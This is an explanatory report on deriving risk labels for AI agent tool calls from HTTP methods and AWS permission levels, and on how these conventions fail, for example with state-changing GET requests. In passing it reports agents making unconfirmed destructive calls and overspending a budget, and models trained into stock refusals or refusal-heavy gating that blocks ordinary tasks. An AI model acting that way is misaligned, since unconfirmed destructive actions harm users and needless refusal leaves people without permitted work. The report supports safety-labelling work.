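# HTTP methods and cloud permission levels as risk labels for AI agent actions

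## What is an action risk label, and what does it mean to inherit one?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using other software. For example, it might search a mailbox, change a booking or query a database, then read the result and decide what to do next. Each request it makes to that software, including the arguments, is a tool call. A risk label on a tool or tool call records how much harm it could do or how hard it would be to undo. People who train agents want many of these labels, and existing software already has similar ones. Web requests carry a method such as GET or DELETE, and cloud providers sort permissions into reading and writing. An inherited label is a risk label copied from such a convention by a fixed rule.

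### Tool calls, HTTP requests and cloud permissions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that servers use to offer tools to a language model. Each tool has a name and a schema for its arguments, and may also have hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". The announcement of the protocol's current version, Model Context Protocol (2026), includes a complete example of a tool call, in which the tool "search" is called with a single argument, "otters".

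That call travels over HTTP, the protocol that browsers and other programs use to talk to web servers. RWTH Aachen's *HTTP Cheat Sheet* shows an HTTP request as a line with the method and address, followed by headers with technical details and then the body. In the otter search, the method is POST, the address is /mcp, and the body holds the tool's name and the argument. HTTP defines some methods as safe, which roughly means that the client asks only to read, and some as idempotent, which means that repeating the same request should have no further effect. GET is defined as both safe and idempotent, and POST as neither.

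When MCP runs over HTTP, it sends every tool call as a POST request, even a harmless search for otters. HTTP does not define POST as a safe method, so a builder who took the label from this outer request would give every tool the same label. The informative method, if there is one, is in the request that the tool's server then sends to the service behind it.

A cloud permission is a named operation that an administrator can allow or forbid for a user or program. In AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the permission s3:GetObject lets its holder retrieve files from the storage service S3. AWS gives each permission an access level: List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. An agent with credentials for an AWS account can attempt whatever its permissions allow, so the list of permissions is also a list of things an agent might do.

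### Why builders want labels, and what labelling by hand costs

Public training data for tool use mostly teaches a model to produce well-formed calls. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, point out that the public collections don't state what a call does to the world, so nobody can check whether a write in a recorded session was necessary, repeated or confirmed. They ran a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 498 office tasks involving calendars, email and to-do lists, and it made 94 destructive calls that the user had not confirmed. The model asked before two thirds of the deletions, but rarely before sending or moving anything.

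The proposed remedy starts by labeling each tool as pure (it only computes from its arguments), read, write or destructive. Each label comes with a rule for the agent, which must propose a destructive call and wait for the user's answer. A program can then replay a session against the labels and find the violations without a human reader or a second model as judge.

*ToolSafe* (2026) labels each proposed call "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" to test guards that step in before the call runs. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal state whether its next call would be low, medium or high risk. For this, they used keywords to assign a risk tier to every call in a large public dataset.

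*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes an alternative to per-call labels, in which safety training uses a language model's pairwise judgements instead of annotations of individual steps. This mostly shifts the problem to the judging model, which must identify the dangerous step, and nobody can look up its answer in advance.

Declaring effects by hand takes little work for a builder who wrote the tools. Kovalenko and Redchych had 35 of them, but AWS has thousands of permissions. Security Boulevard's *Amazon Web Services Identity and Access Management by the Numbers* (2020) counted almost 8,000, and Montoro's *Unwanted Permissions that may impact security when using the ReadOnlyAccess policy* (2022) counted more than 12,000. The newest dated count, in Ecosyste.ms' *AWS IAM Tracker*, is 18,883 across 424 services in May 2025. An undated snapshot, the *AWS IAM Data Dashboard*, lists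 437 services and 10,117 permissions at the Write level alone. The sources count differently, but their totals suggest growth of roughly forty permissions a week since 2020. At two minutes per permission, one person would need about 630 hours to label the May 2025 list.

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) found 98,291 tools on the servers they could reach through the official MCP registry, a larger catalogue than AWS's.

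Projects that label tools at scale therefore take shortcuts. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) labels 6,108 tools on a five-level scale. Three language models rated the tools from their names and descriptions, and the researchers reviewed the 777 tools on which the models' ratings differed by two or more levels. One human expert, rating 150 randomly chosen tools without seeing the released labels, chose the same level for 60.0% of them. The larger disagreements mostly concerned access to personal, financial or health data, where the expert was stricter. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) presents a registry of 536 tools with ratings for how far each action can be undone. Human review produced 148 of the ratings, 139 of them by a reviewer approving an AI's proposals in batches.

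Inheritance removes nearly all of this work. The rule can be one line long, such as "GET is low risk and everything else needs review." For AWS, it could be "List and Read are low, Tagging and Write are medium, and Permissions management is high." Such a rule labels a whole catalogue in a second and gives the same answer every time. But people wrote these conventions for other purposes, which don't require measuring harm. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, explains that the marks on HTTP methods allow caching and automatic retries. The AWS levels help administrators summarise what a policy grants.

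### What "risk" can mean

Harm is also more than one thing. A tool call can be risky in at least seven ways:

1. Change of state. The call leaves stored data different from before. A search does not do this. Saving a draft email does, harmlessly.
2. Recoverability. Can someone restore the earlier state, and at what cost? Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the prior state exists, the agent can write it back on its own authority, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.
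3. Severity, meaning how bad the result is for the people it touches. A lost test file and a lost payroll file may be equally unrecoverable. The grading instructions in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) combine the severity of an outcome with its likelihood, and reduce the rating where the user can still step in.
4. Disclosure. Information reaches someone who should not have it. Nothing stored has to change, and a backup is no help.
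5. Change of authority. The call alters who may do what. The AWS permission iam:AttachGroupPolicy, for example, lets its holder attach a set of permissions to a whole group of users.
6. Effects on outsiders. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent sends an offer, a supplier acts on it, and the agent then withdraws the offer. The withdrawal works, but the supplier's action stands.
7. Money spent. Trofimov and Novikov also describe an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same moment. Both calls succeed and together they break the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

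These cannot be ranked on a single scale. Trofimov and Novikov make a related point about operations in general. Several additions to a counter give the same total in any order, although repeating one changes the total. Repeating a deletion has no further effect, but it matters a good deal whether the deletion comes before or after an edit.

Most labels merge several of the seven consequences. Kovalenko and Redchych use "destructive" for removing data, reaching other people and moving money. The middle level in Li and colleagues' scheme covers both access to sensitive data and lasting writes. Merging does little damage if the only decision is whether to ask the user first, but it makes a wrong label hard to diagnose, because nobody can tell which consequence the labeller overlooked. The community reference aws.permissions.cloud keeps some consequences separate. Besides the access level, it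 has separate tags for actions that could return credentials, return stored data, expose resources to the public or let a user gain more privileges.

### One task, four calls

Suppose a company asks an agent to clear out the records of customers who have ordered nothing since the start of 2020. The agent lists the inactive customers, reads a few records to confirm they belong on the list, exports the whole set to an archive file, and then deletes the records one by one. The HTTP addresses below are invented but typical. The AWS permissions are the ones the same steps would need if the company kept each record as a file in S3.

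| Step | HTTP request | Label from the method | AWS permission | Label from the access level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | GET /customers?last_order_before=2020 | safe | s3:ListBucket | List |
| Read | GET /customers/4417 | safe | s3:GetObject | Read |
| Export | GET /customers/export?last_order_before=2020 | safe | s3:GetObject, once per file | Read |
| Delete | DELETE /customers/4417 | not safe | s3:DeleteObject | Write |

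Both conventions draw the line between the export and the deletion, which is right for changes of state but wrong for disclosure. They give reading one record and copying forty thousand the same label. If the export file lands in a folder that a contractor can open, the customers' names, addresses and purchases are exposed, and no later call can undo that. The deleted records, however, may be recoverable from the export.

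The export's label also depends on the developer's choice of HTTP method, which has nothing to do with customers. If the developer had used POST, a common choice for long-running jobs, the inherited label would change to "not safe", even though the file would contain the same records. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) avoids this by rating each call together with its arguments, so a narrow read and a bulk export through the same tool can get different tiers. This requires a person, or at least a rule, to check the arguments, whereas a label copied from the method or the permission is not based on them.

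### Two kinds of error

An inherited label can understate or overstate a call's risk. A false-safe label is a low-risk label on a call with serious consequences, such as the export. A false alarm is a high-risk label on a harmless call, such as the otter search if a builder labels it by its POST method.

Wrongly allowing an action can do more lasting harm than wrongly refusing one. A person can usually resume an unfinished retail task the next day, but nobody can take back a leaked customer list. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) observe in *POLAR* that one irreversible mistake can undo hours of correct work, and that no amount of later reasoning repairs it. Their own system shows the drawback of erring toward refusal. It refuses any state-changing call that it cannot find a good enough way to undo, using reversibility relations that a person writes by hand for each domain. On simulated retail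 customer service, average task scores fell for five of the six models they tested, in the worst case from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores do not measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

Let p be the share of serious calls among all calls under one label, L the average loss when a serious call goes through, and c the loss from stopping a harmless one. The average loss per call is pL if the whole class is marked low risk, and (1 − p)c if it is marked high risk and review catches every serious call. High risk is therefore the better label whenever p is greater than c/(L + c). If a leak is a thousand times as harmful as an interruption, the threshold is about one call in a thousand, so low risk is the wrong label for GET even if it is right for 99.5% of GET requests.

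The formula flatters caution, though. A person who has to approve every read soon approves without looking, and then review catches very little.

A single rule can produce both errors. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent sessions under several approval policies, including a plain split between reading and writing. The read/write policy would have triggered 1,895 approval requests over 1,209 harmless sessions, or about one and a half per session, though some were no doubt worth making. It would have stopped only 18 of the 29 attack actions that they could trace. Stopping the other 11 depends on whether a policy counts fetching a web page as a possible leak, and a read/write split cannot make that distinction.

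A wrong label does more damage in training data than at a gate, because the model can carry the habit it learns over to tools that were never in the data. Kovalenko and Redchych saw this happen with excess caution. About 1,750 of their 21,000 training examples contained stock refusals such as "I don't have access to a tool that can do that". Training on the full set lowered a model's score on the single-turn part of a standard function-calling test from 88.0 to 31.4. Filtering out the refusals and limiting the number of other examples in which the model made no call brought the score back to 84.8. Stock refusals are not risk labels, but they show how readily a small model learns to hold back. The problem was noticed quickly because a model that won't call its tools fails an ordinary test, but that test would not catch a model that exports customer records without asking.

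## What do HTTP's terms "safe" and "idempotent" promise?

A rule such as "GET is low risk" relies on the HTTP standard's term "safe", which means less than the everyday word suggests. The current definition dates from June 2022, when RFC Editor (2022) announced the publication of RFC 9110. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which the IETF publishes its standards.)

### The definitions

*HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110), by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, calls a method safe if its meaning is essentially read-only, meaning that "the client does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. It adds that reasonable use of a safe method "is not expected to cause any harm ...". A method is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect on the server as one.

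The official list of methods is the *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), kept by IANA, the body that maintains the internet's technical registries. It lists whether each method is safe and whether it is idempotent. IANA last updated it in June 2026.

| Method | What the client asks for | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | A copy of the resource's current state | yes | yes |
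| HEAD | The same as GET, without the content | yes | yes |
| OPTIONS | A description of the ways to communicate with the resource | yes | yes |
| TRACE | An echo of the request, for testing | yes | yes |
| QUERY | The answer to a query in the request's body | yes | yes |
| PUT | Create or replace the resource with the enclosed content | no | yes |
| DELETE | Remove the resource | no | yes |
| POST | Process the enclosed content by the resource's own rules | no | no |
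| PATCH | Change part of the resource | no | no |

A "no" here means only that clients have no promise to rely on. The IETF's newest HTTP standard, RFC 10008, uses the more careful "potentially no" for POST under both properties, which allows for harmless calls such as the otter search.

The full registry lists 40 methods, many of them from extensions for editing documents on the web. The nine safe methods are all idempotent too. Another 27 are idempotent but not safe, and only POST, PATCH, CONNECT and LOCK are neither.

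### How the terms came about

Berners-Lee (1993), in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP)*, a draft by the web's inventor, made the person named in a request's "From" line responsible for the method performed. A year later Berners-Lee (1994), in *An alarming trend in METHOD=POST forms (an FYI)*, wrote that GET must be idempotent, meaning that its users change nothing, commit themselves to nothing "except cost of access", and always get the same logical result from the same address. A program could then keep a copy of the result, or fetch a page before anyone asked for it.

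The developers who discussed the draft standard always read "changes nothing" loosely. Koen Holtman argued in 1995 that a GET request should be allowed to increase a page counter, but not to send mail, order products or subscribe someone to a mailing list. His test was whether the request had a side effect of unexpected significance to the user or others, which is closer to a judgement about harm than a rule about stored data.

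People once wrongly used "idempotent" for the property that HTTP now calls "safe". In January 1996 Jeffrey Mogul, an engineer at Digital Equipment Corporation, pointed out that people who build distributed systems call an operation idempotent if it has the same side effects whether it runs once or many times. The working group eventually separated the two ideas, and Dan Connolly explained the renaming in 1999.

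The word "safe" entered the RFC series in May 1996 with RFC 1945, IETF's *HTTP/1.0* (1996). Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods* reproduces the relevant passage, which says that a browser acts on its user's behalf and should make the user aware of actions with unexpected significance. By convention, GET and HEAD should only retrieve, so a browser can present other methods, such as POST, in a special way to warn the user that an action may be unsafe.

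According to the same passage, nobody can ensure that a server produces no side effects in response to a GET, but the important point is that the user did not request them and "therefore cannot be held accountable for them". So from the beginning, the term "safe" determined both when browsers should warn users and who was to blame if a supposedly harmless request did damage.

Roy Fielding, who edited several versions of the standard, once replied to a developer who routinely built applications with non-idempotent GET requests for "a captive audience". Fielding (1996) told him that he was accepting personal responsibility for any loss of property that followed, and that the section on safe methods "sounds like legalese precisely because it is legalese". He also insisted that the client must know whether a method is safe before first using it, since a notice in the response would come too late.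 The method is attractive as a source of risk labels because it is available before the call runs.

In 1997, RFC 2068 added PUT and DELETE to the examples of methods that deserve a warning (copy in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia). It also gave the first definition of idempotence in an RFC. A method is idempotent if the side effects of N > 0 identical requests are the same as those of a single request (*Idempotent Methods*, Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia). In the 1999 revision, RFC 2616, Fielding and his co-authors replaced "should never" with "SHOULD NOT", which in standards language permits exceptions for good reasons (*Method Definitions*).

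Most of today's wording was in place by 2014. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014) separates safe from unsafe methods so that search engines' crawlers can follow links, and browsers can load pages in advance, "without fear of causing harm". Under the same specification, browsers should still make unsafe actions recognisable to the user.

But in the standard, Fielding and colleagues count crawlers, household appliances and light bulbs as "user agents" along with browsers, and they note that no human need be present when a request is sent. Even where a standard requires the user's confirmation, a setting chosen in advance can satisfy it. An AI agent's software fits the description of a user agent well enough, so using an unsafe method does not guarantee that anyone sees a warning.

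### What the client requests and what the server does

The definition of "safe" explicitly allows a safe method to trigger harmful behaviour. Fielding and colleagues give two examples. Most servers log each request, and a log can fill the disk and crash the server. Clicking a web advertisement also sends a safe request, which often charges the advertiser's account. Neither case breaks the standard, because the client asked only for a page.

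Different people write HTTP clients and servers, and the protocol deliberately hides how a service works inside. Fielding and colleagues therefore conclude that they can define only the form of the messages, what the messages are meant to request, and how recipients should behave, not what happens behind the interface.

The definition of idempotence changed in the same way. The 1997 version referred to actual side effects. According to a record of the IETF working group's 2007 discussion, this caused trouble because a version-control extension could make PUT create side effects that an ordinary client did not expect when it retried a request. Fielding answered that the old definition should be ignored, because idempotence concerns the effect the client expects at the interface, not what the server does to produce it. The later standards therefore refer to the "intended effect", and they allow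 a server to log every repetition or save a new revision each time.

This was a sensible repair for a protocol, but it made both terms weaker evidence about consequences. Graham Klyne (2002) had already objected that defining "safe" in terms of accountability was vague, and that he could not see how to test it. His objection is serious for risk labels. A tester can detect a missing record by comparing a database before and after a GET request, but cannot tell from that comparison whether the client asked for the deletion in the standard's sense. Anyone labeling consequences has to count the deletion, whoever was to blame.

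### Who has to keep the promise

A web address can itself contain an instruction. *HTTP Semantics* gives the example of an editing system that uses addresses ending in "page?do=delete". A crawler that follows every link will send a GET request to any such address it finds linked on a page. Fielding and colleagues write that the resource owner, meaning whoever runs the service at that address, "MUST disable or disallow that action" when a request arrives with a safe method. In an RFC, a capitalised "MUST" is an absolute requirement. They warn that an owner who ignores it can expect "unfortunate side effects" when automated programs visit every address they find.

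Nothing in the protocol enforces this. When GET /page?do=delete arrives, the server runs whatever code its developer attached to that address. The client can't inspect that code through HTTP, and the response can look like any other page. The IETF's *Building Protocols with HTTP* also prohibits applications built on HTTP from redefining what the methods mean, but a developer can break this rule without the request failing. Some services do have GET addresses that change things.

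A builder who labels every GET request "low risk" is trusting every developer whose service the agent can reach to make GET requests read-only. That may be reasonable for a company's own well-tested services, but it is much less reasonable for an agent that fetches arbitrary addresses from the web.

### Idempotence is about retries, not recovery

Let s be the server's state before a request and f(s) the state the request is meant to produce. A safe request satisfies f(s) = s. An idempotent request satisfies f(f(s)) = f(s), so sending it again is meant to change nothing further. The first condition implies the second, so every safe method is also idempotent.

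Idempotence helps clients deal with lost connections. Suppose a client sends a PUT request and the connection closes before the response arrives. The client cannot know whether the server acted, but because PUT is idempotent, it can open a new connection and send the request again. Repeating a POST request might place a second order, so Fielding and colleagues advise clients not to retry such requests automatically unless they know by other means that a retry is harmless. Proxies, which pass requests between client and server, must never automatically retry non-idempotent requests.

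MDN's *Idempotent*, a page in a widely used reference for web developers, says that "no harm is done" if several identical idempotent requests reach the server. That is true only of the extra requests, since the first may already have done all the harm.

In the customer clear-out, the record is gone after the first DELETE /customers/4417 request. A second request leaves it gone, although the server may now answer with an error. DELETE is therefore idempotent, but the loss may be permanent. Fielding and colleagues compare the method to the Unix command "rm" and explain that it removes the link between an address and the data behind it. The server may or may not destroy the data itself.

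Recovery requires an operation g for which g(f(s)) = s. Idempotence does not help to find one and in a sense makes it harder. If an idempotent request changes state s, it leads to f(s) from both s and f(s), so the final state alone doesn't show which one preceded it. After the DELETE, a database without record 4417 looks the same whether the record existed a minute ago or never did. Recovering the record requires stored information about the earlier state, such as a backup or a revision history, and the standard treats a revision history as optional for the server. By contrast, adding one to a counter is not idempotent, but subtracting one reverses it exactly.

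### Idempotent steps can form a sequence that is not idempotent

Agents usually send a series of requests, and the retry guarantee does not extend to a series. Mogul (1997), in *Proposed resolution for IDEMPOTENT issue*, gave an example with three resources and four requests, each a GET or a PUT. With price lists in place of his letters, an agent reads the current list, saves it to an archive address, reads the new list, and saves that over the current one.

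| | Current list | New list | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | March prices | April prices | empty |
| After one run | April prices | April prices | March prices |
| After a second run | April prices | April prices | April prices |

Each of the four requests is idempotent, so repeating any one of them immediately does no damage. But repeating the whole series overwrites the archive, and the March prices no longer exist at any of the three addresses. An agent that loses track of its progress and restarts the task therefore destroys the backup that was supposed to make the update recoverable, using only methods listed as idempotent in the registry.

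Mogul's warning was added to RFC 2616 in 1999, with the explanation that a sequence is not idempotent if its result depends on a value that the same sequence later modifies. The 2014 and 2022 definitions omit the warning. Another mailing-list message, *Idempotent sequences of methods*, argues more broadly that a client cannot in general assume that a series containing both reads and a PUT or DELETE is idempotent. The client would have to know that the resources are independent, which it cannot tell from their addresses. For example, deleting /a may or may not also delete /a/b/c.

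### QUERY, a safe method with a body

The HTTP QUERY Method, still a draft in 2025, became RFC 10008 in June 2026 and added a new entry to the method table. It is a Proposed Standard, the first of the IETF's two standards levels. RFC 9110 is already at the second, Internet Standard. QUERY is the first new standard HTTP method since PATCH in 2010, according to InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026).

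It fills a gap between GET and POST. A GET request carries its search terms in the address, since HTTP gives the body of a GET request no general meaning. A search for two thousand customer numbers may not fit in the address, because a request can pass through several systems with unknown limits on length. Addresses are also more likely than bodies to be logged or bookmarked, which is a problem if the search terms include a patient's name.

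Developers have therefore long sent big or sensitive searches by POST. The server handles them as reads, but software between client and server cannot distinguish such a search from an order or a deletion. The QUERY method also puts the search in the body, but it is explicitly safe and idempotent, so caches can store the answer and clients can retry after a lost connection. If a service adopts QUERY for these searches, risk labels inherited from HTTP methods no longer falsely flag them as writes.

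The QUERY method does not make it any rarer for a request to be labeled safe when it is not. RFC 10008 describes a QUERY request that asks an address book for names and email addresses. In one version, the server also stores the result at a new address, where a later GET request can fetch it. The standard allows this because QUERY is safe "with regard to the target resource" and the server may create additional resources. A safe request can therefore leave behind a stored copy of personal data. The RFC recommends that the new address not reveal sensitive parts of the query, but the service decides who may open the stored copy.

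QUERY also accepts database languages such as SQL, so the request body could contain either a search or a command to delete a table. The method requires the service to treat the request as a read, but, as with "page?do=delete", the service has to enforce this itself.

### The two properties and the seven kinds of consequence

Set against the seven ways in which a tool call can be risky, the definitions cover rather little.

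| Consequence | If the method is safe | If the method is idempotent |
|---|---|---|
| Change of state | The client asks for none | A repeat asks for no further change |
| Recoverability | The client asks for nothing that would need undoing | No information |
| Severity | Reasonable use should not cause harm, with no scale | No information |
| Disclosure | No information about who may see the response | No information |
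| Change of authority | The client asks for none | A repeat asks for no further change |
| Effects on outsiders | The client asks for none, but an advertiser may still pay for a click | A repeat is not meant to add to them |
| Money spent | The client makes no purchase, but access may cost money | A repeat is not meant to cost more |

Disclosure is the biggest gap, because the condition f(s) = s covers only the server's state, while a leak happens through its response. A mass export of customer records may not be "reasonable use", but the standard gives no test for that. A GET request can also leak authority by returning a password, which lets whoever reads it do more than before without changing anyone's permissions.

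Data can also leave in the request itself. Fielding and colleagues suggest POST over GET for some sensitive form data, because a GET request exposes the data in the address. For such data, a rule that marks GET as low risk and POST as high risk would favor the less private method.

Idempotence is worth recording if an agent has to decide whether to resend a call after a lost connection, but it is a misleading measure of risk. The registry marks both DELETE and ACL, the method that sets who may access a resource, as idempotent. A builder who assumed idempotent methods were less risky would rate deleting a customer's record as less risky than saving a draft email with POST.

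## When does a GET request change something, and how common is it?

A GET address such as "page?do=delete" causes no trouble as long as people click the link on purpose, but a program written on the assumption that GET only reads may follow the link and delete something by accident.

### Google Web Accelerator

In May 2005, users of Backpack, an online organiser from the software company 37signals, reported that their pages were disappearing. The company's developers traced the losses to Google Web Accelerator, a program that fetched the pages behind links in advance to make them load faster. They explained in Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005) that the program was in effect clicking every link on the page, including "delete this" and "cancel that". Pop-up questions such as "Are you sure?" didn't prevent this, because the program fetched the link's address without triggering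 them. According to eWeek, a few users of Backpack and its sister product Basecamp complained that whole accounts were gone.

Passwords did not help either, because Web Accelerator ran in the user's own browser and could follow links behind a login that search engine crawlers never reached. An AI agent working under a user's login can also follow such links. Web Accelerator skipped encrypted (HTTPS) pages, an exception that would cover most of the web today.

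Readers of the blog added other cases. One had lost sales leads from a company database. Another could not stay signed in to webmail because Web Accelerator kept following the sign-out link. A developer had built systems that lock a record for everyone else when someone opens it for editing, so fetching links in advance would lock everything. But some readers tested the program on their own delete links and lost nothing, and it remained unclear exactly which links it followed.

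Google had relied on the convention and 37signals had broken it, but developers disagreed about who was to blame. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals pointed out that the standard then in force said only that GET "SHOULD NOT" do more than retrieve. Many developers had thought that putting pages behind a login justified an exception. Ryan Tomayko, another developer, answered that people had once defended pages that worked only in Internet Explorer in much the same way. Whoever was to blame, a rule that marks GET as low risk would have labeled all the deletions low risk.

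37signals began refusing any request with the header that Web Accelerator added when it fetched pages in advance. Ian Bicking, a programmer, noticed that a later version of the program seemed to skip addresses containing a question mark. A labelling rule based on question marks would flag a harmless search such as GET /customers?last_order_before=2020 and miss a deletion such as GET /pages/12/delete.

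### Mail scanners and unsubscribe links

Mailing lists ran into the same problem. A bulk email can carry an unsubscribe link in its header, but anti-spam software often fetches every link in a message to check for malicious sites. The email specialist John Levine explained in *One-click unsubscription* (Internet and e-mail policy and practice, 2016) that this is reasonable because a criminal could hide malware behind a fake unsubscribe link. But the sender cannot tell a scanner's GET request from a subscriber's. If fetching the link unsubscribes people immediately, scanners remove subscribers who never clicked it.

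Senders therefore added a page with a confirmation button, which scanners don't press. This prevented accidental unsubscribes, but it also kept mail providers from unsubscribing people automatically, for example when someone reported a message as junk.

*Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017), published by the IETF as RFC 8058, solved this by giving GET and POST different functions at the same address. A GET request can still bring up the confirmation page, while a POST request with the fixed text "List-Unsubscribe=One-Click" unsubscribes the user immediately. The mail provider must not send the POST without the user's consent. The design depends on scanners sending GET requests and not POST requests. Levine admitted that not everyone follows the rules for the two methods, but thought they were usually followed on the web.

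An inherited label would have wrongly marked an unsubscribe link as safe before the change, but would have correctly marked the unsubscribe POST as not safe afterwards. The harm was small because people can usually subscribe again.

Levine and Herkula also forbid servers from redirecting the POST, because many browsers have turned redirected POST requests into GET requests. A label based on the first request can therefore differ from one based on the request that takes effect.

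RFC 8058 covers only the address in the header. Five years later, Spam Resource's *I love RFC 8058 and you should, too* (2022) reported that security software still followed links in the body of messages and unsubscribed people from mailing lists. Its author doubted that this happened millions of times, but described clients who were furious because their chief executive had stopped receiving the company's mail. An agent that opened every link in an inbox to summarise it would unsubscribe people in the same way.

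### Telegram's interface for bots

Some public interfaces are designed to accept GET requests that perform actions. Telegram, a messaging service, lets programs called bots send messages with either GET or POST. In Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, a connection opened with a GET request can run commands.

The choice of HTTP method can be arbitrary. In one programming library for Telegram bots, "getMe", which fetches basic information about the bot, and "deleteMessage", which removes a message from a chat, both use GET. A note in the library's documentation, Hackage's *Telegram.Bot.API.Methods*, gives the reason: "deleting by POST method was bugged, so we use GET".

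Here the programmer who relies on the convention writes the labelling rule, which would mark both calls as safe. Without the bug, the library would presumably have used POST, and the rule would have labelled the same deletion "not safe".

Crawlers are unlikely to find these addresses because each contains the bot's secret token, which is probably why the design causes so little trouble. But an agent that runs the bot has the token and can request them.

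### Why the same address accepts both methods

Most web developers use a framework, ready-made code that reads each HTTP request and passes it to the right function. For *When POST Becomes GET*, Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo (2026) read the documentation of popular frameworks and built small test applications to see how easily a function written for POST would also respond to GET.

They looked for two framework behaviors. A framework may let requests with any method reach a function unless the developer restricts the methods. It may also combine data from the address, where GET requests carry it, with data from the body, where POST requests carry it. If a framework does both, the function can't easily detect which method the client used.

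| Framework | Does a function accept any method by default? | Does it combine data from the address and the body? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PHP | Yes | Yes, if the developer uses the combined variable |
| Spring MVC, ASP.NET Core | Only with a general-purpose route | Partly |
| Django | Yes, for plain functions | No |
| Laravel, Flask, Rails, Sinatra, Gin | No | Fully or partly |
| Express, FastAPI, NestJS, Next.js, SvelteKit | Generally no | No |

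A developer can therefore create a state-changing GET address without meaning to. In plain PHP, a script that saves a form can do so on a GET request if the developer forgets to check the method. An administrator can also configure Nginx, a widely used web server that can sit between the client and the application, to change a request's method before passing it on.

GraphQL, a query language that many services use for their programming interfaces, has stricter rules. It divides operations into queries, which should only read, and mutations, which change something. Under its draft rules for HTTP, servers must accept queries by POST and may also accept them by GET, but must not run a mutation by GET. For a GraphQL tool, it is better to base the label on the operation's type than on the HTTP method, because a POST request can contain either a query or a mutation.

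### Replaying POST requests as GET requests

Golinelli and colleagues then measured how often real sites treat GET and POST alike. They took the top 10,000 sites from a May 2026 popularity ranking and had an automated browser explore up to ten pages on each. It filled in forms with harmless values, clicked buttons and recorded the resulting POST requests. This produced 21,280 requests from 3,200 sites. Their software could convert 14,244 of them to GET requests, by moving the data from the body into the address, and resend them.

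Some servers return the same page whatever data they receive, so a matching response alone proves little. As a control, the software also sent a GET with no data for each request. Golinelli and colleagues counted a request as interchangeable only if the GET with data returned the same response as the POST and the empty GET did not.

Two responses matched if they had the same status code and were at least 95% similar in structure. The comparison did not require identical text, because pages often contain a date or counter that changes. For web pages, it covered only the sequence of HTML tags.

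| GET with data matches the POST | Empty GET matches the POST | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1,228 | 8.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 1,782 | 12.5% |
| No | Yes | 242 | 1.7% |
| No | No | 10,992 | 77.2% |

Without the control, 3,010 requests would have looked interchangeable instead of 1,228. The 1,228 requests came from 407 sites, or 4.1% of all the sites and 14.9% of the 2,734 where the software could replay at least one POST.

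A reviewer then checked 30 of the interchangeable requests and 30 of those where neither GET matched. The reviewer agreed with the software's comparison of the POST and the converted GET in all 60 cases, although in one interchangeable case the empty GET also seemed to give the same result. However, finding no missed matches among 30 requests is compatible with a true miss rate of up to almost 10%. A rate that high would mean roughly a thousand more interchangeable requests among 10,992.

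Golinelli and colleagues also used keywords in the addresses, data and responses to guess what each request was for. Search and filtering made up 30.9% of the interchangeable requests, analytics and tracking 15.1%, general programming interfaces 9.9%, and logins and other authentication 8.9%. A broader group of potentially sensitive functions, including logins, account settings, shopping carts and publishing, made up 31.5% of the interchangeable requests and 32.5% of all replayed requests.

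Developers seem to have been only slightly more careful to separate the methods for sensitive functions than for search boxes. About 8.4% of the replayed requests in the sensitive group were interchangeable, compared with 9.5% in the group that the researchers considered less sensitive. However, the keywords are a crude guide, and a "login" request may have counted as interchangeable only because both methods returned the same error message.

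#### Defences that apply only to POST

Websites also rely on the method for their own security. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. A common defence is to put a secret token in each form and refuse requests without it. Frameworks typically check the token only for methods such as POST, since a GET request is not supposed to change anything.

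Golinelli and colleagues took 115 interchangeable requests that seemed to contain such a token and repeated them with the token missing or altered. In seven cases, on two sites, the server rejected the POST but accepted the equivalent GET. The software on those sites apparently treated GET requests as safe, the same mistake as in a rule that labels GET as low risk. In another 78 cases the server accepted both, so the experiment found no evidence that the server checked the token. In most of the remaining cases, the result was inconclusive or the original POST no longer worked.

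Caches, which keep copies of responses to save time, also generally store only responses to GET. The researchers found 56 interchangeable requests, on nine sites, where slightly altering the address caused a cache to store a response that the site generates anew for each request. Responses to another 136, on 50 sites, were cacheable without altering the address. If such a response contained personal data, the cache could disclose it to a stranger without any change to the site's records. The researchers did not log in to any site, so they could not show that this happened.

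#### Limits of the study

The 4.1% does not measure how often GET requests change state. To avoid doing damage, the crawler skipped buttons and addresses whose wording suggested a destructive action, and it avoided signing out and uploading files. Because it had no logins, it never reached most of the functions where a wrong request could do serious harm. Two matching responses also do not prove that anything changed on the server, since a search that works with either method is harmless with both.

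The researchers also started from POST requests, so they had no sample of the GET requests that sites normally receive. Their result still matters for inherited labels, because on about one popular site in 25, at least one operation would be labeled "safe" or "not safe" depending only on which HTTP method the client used.

### How many GET requests change something?

The oldest count is from 2005, when a security tester reported on the WebApp Sec mailing list that over 90% of more than 100 websites accepted GET for forms that specified POST. The tester did not explain how the sites were chosen or what counted as acceptance, so the figure cannot be used to show a trend.

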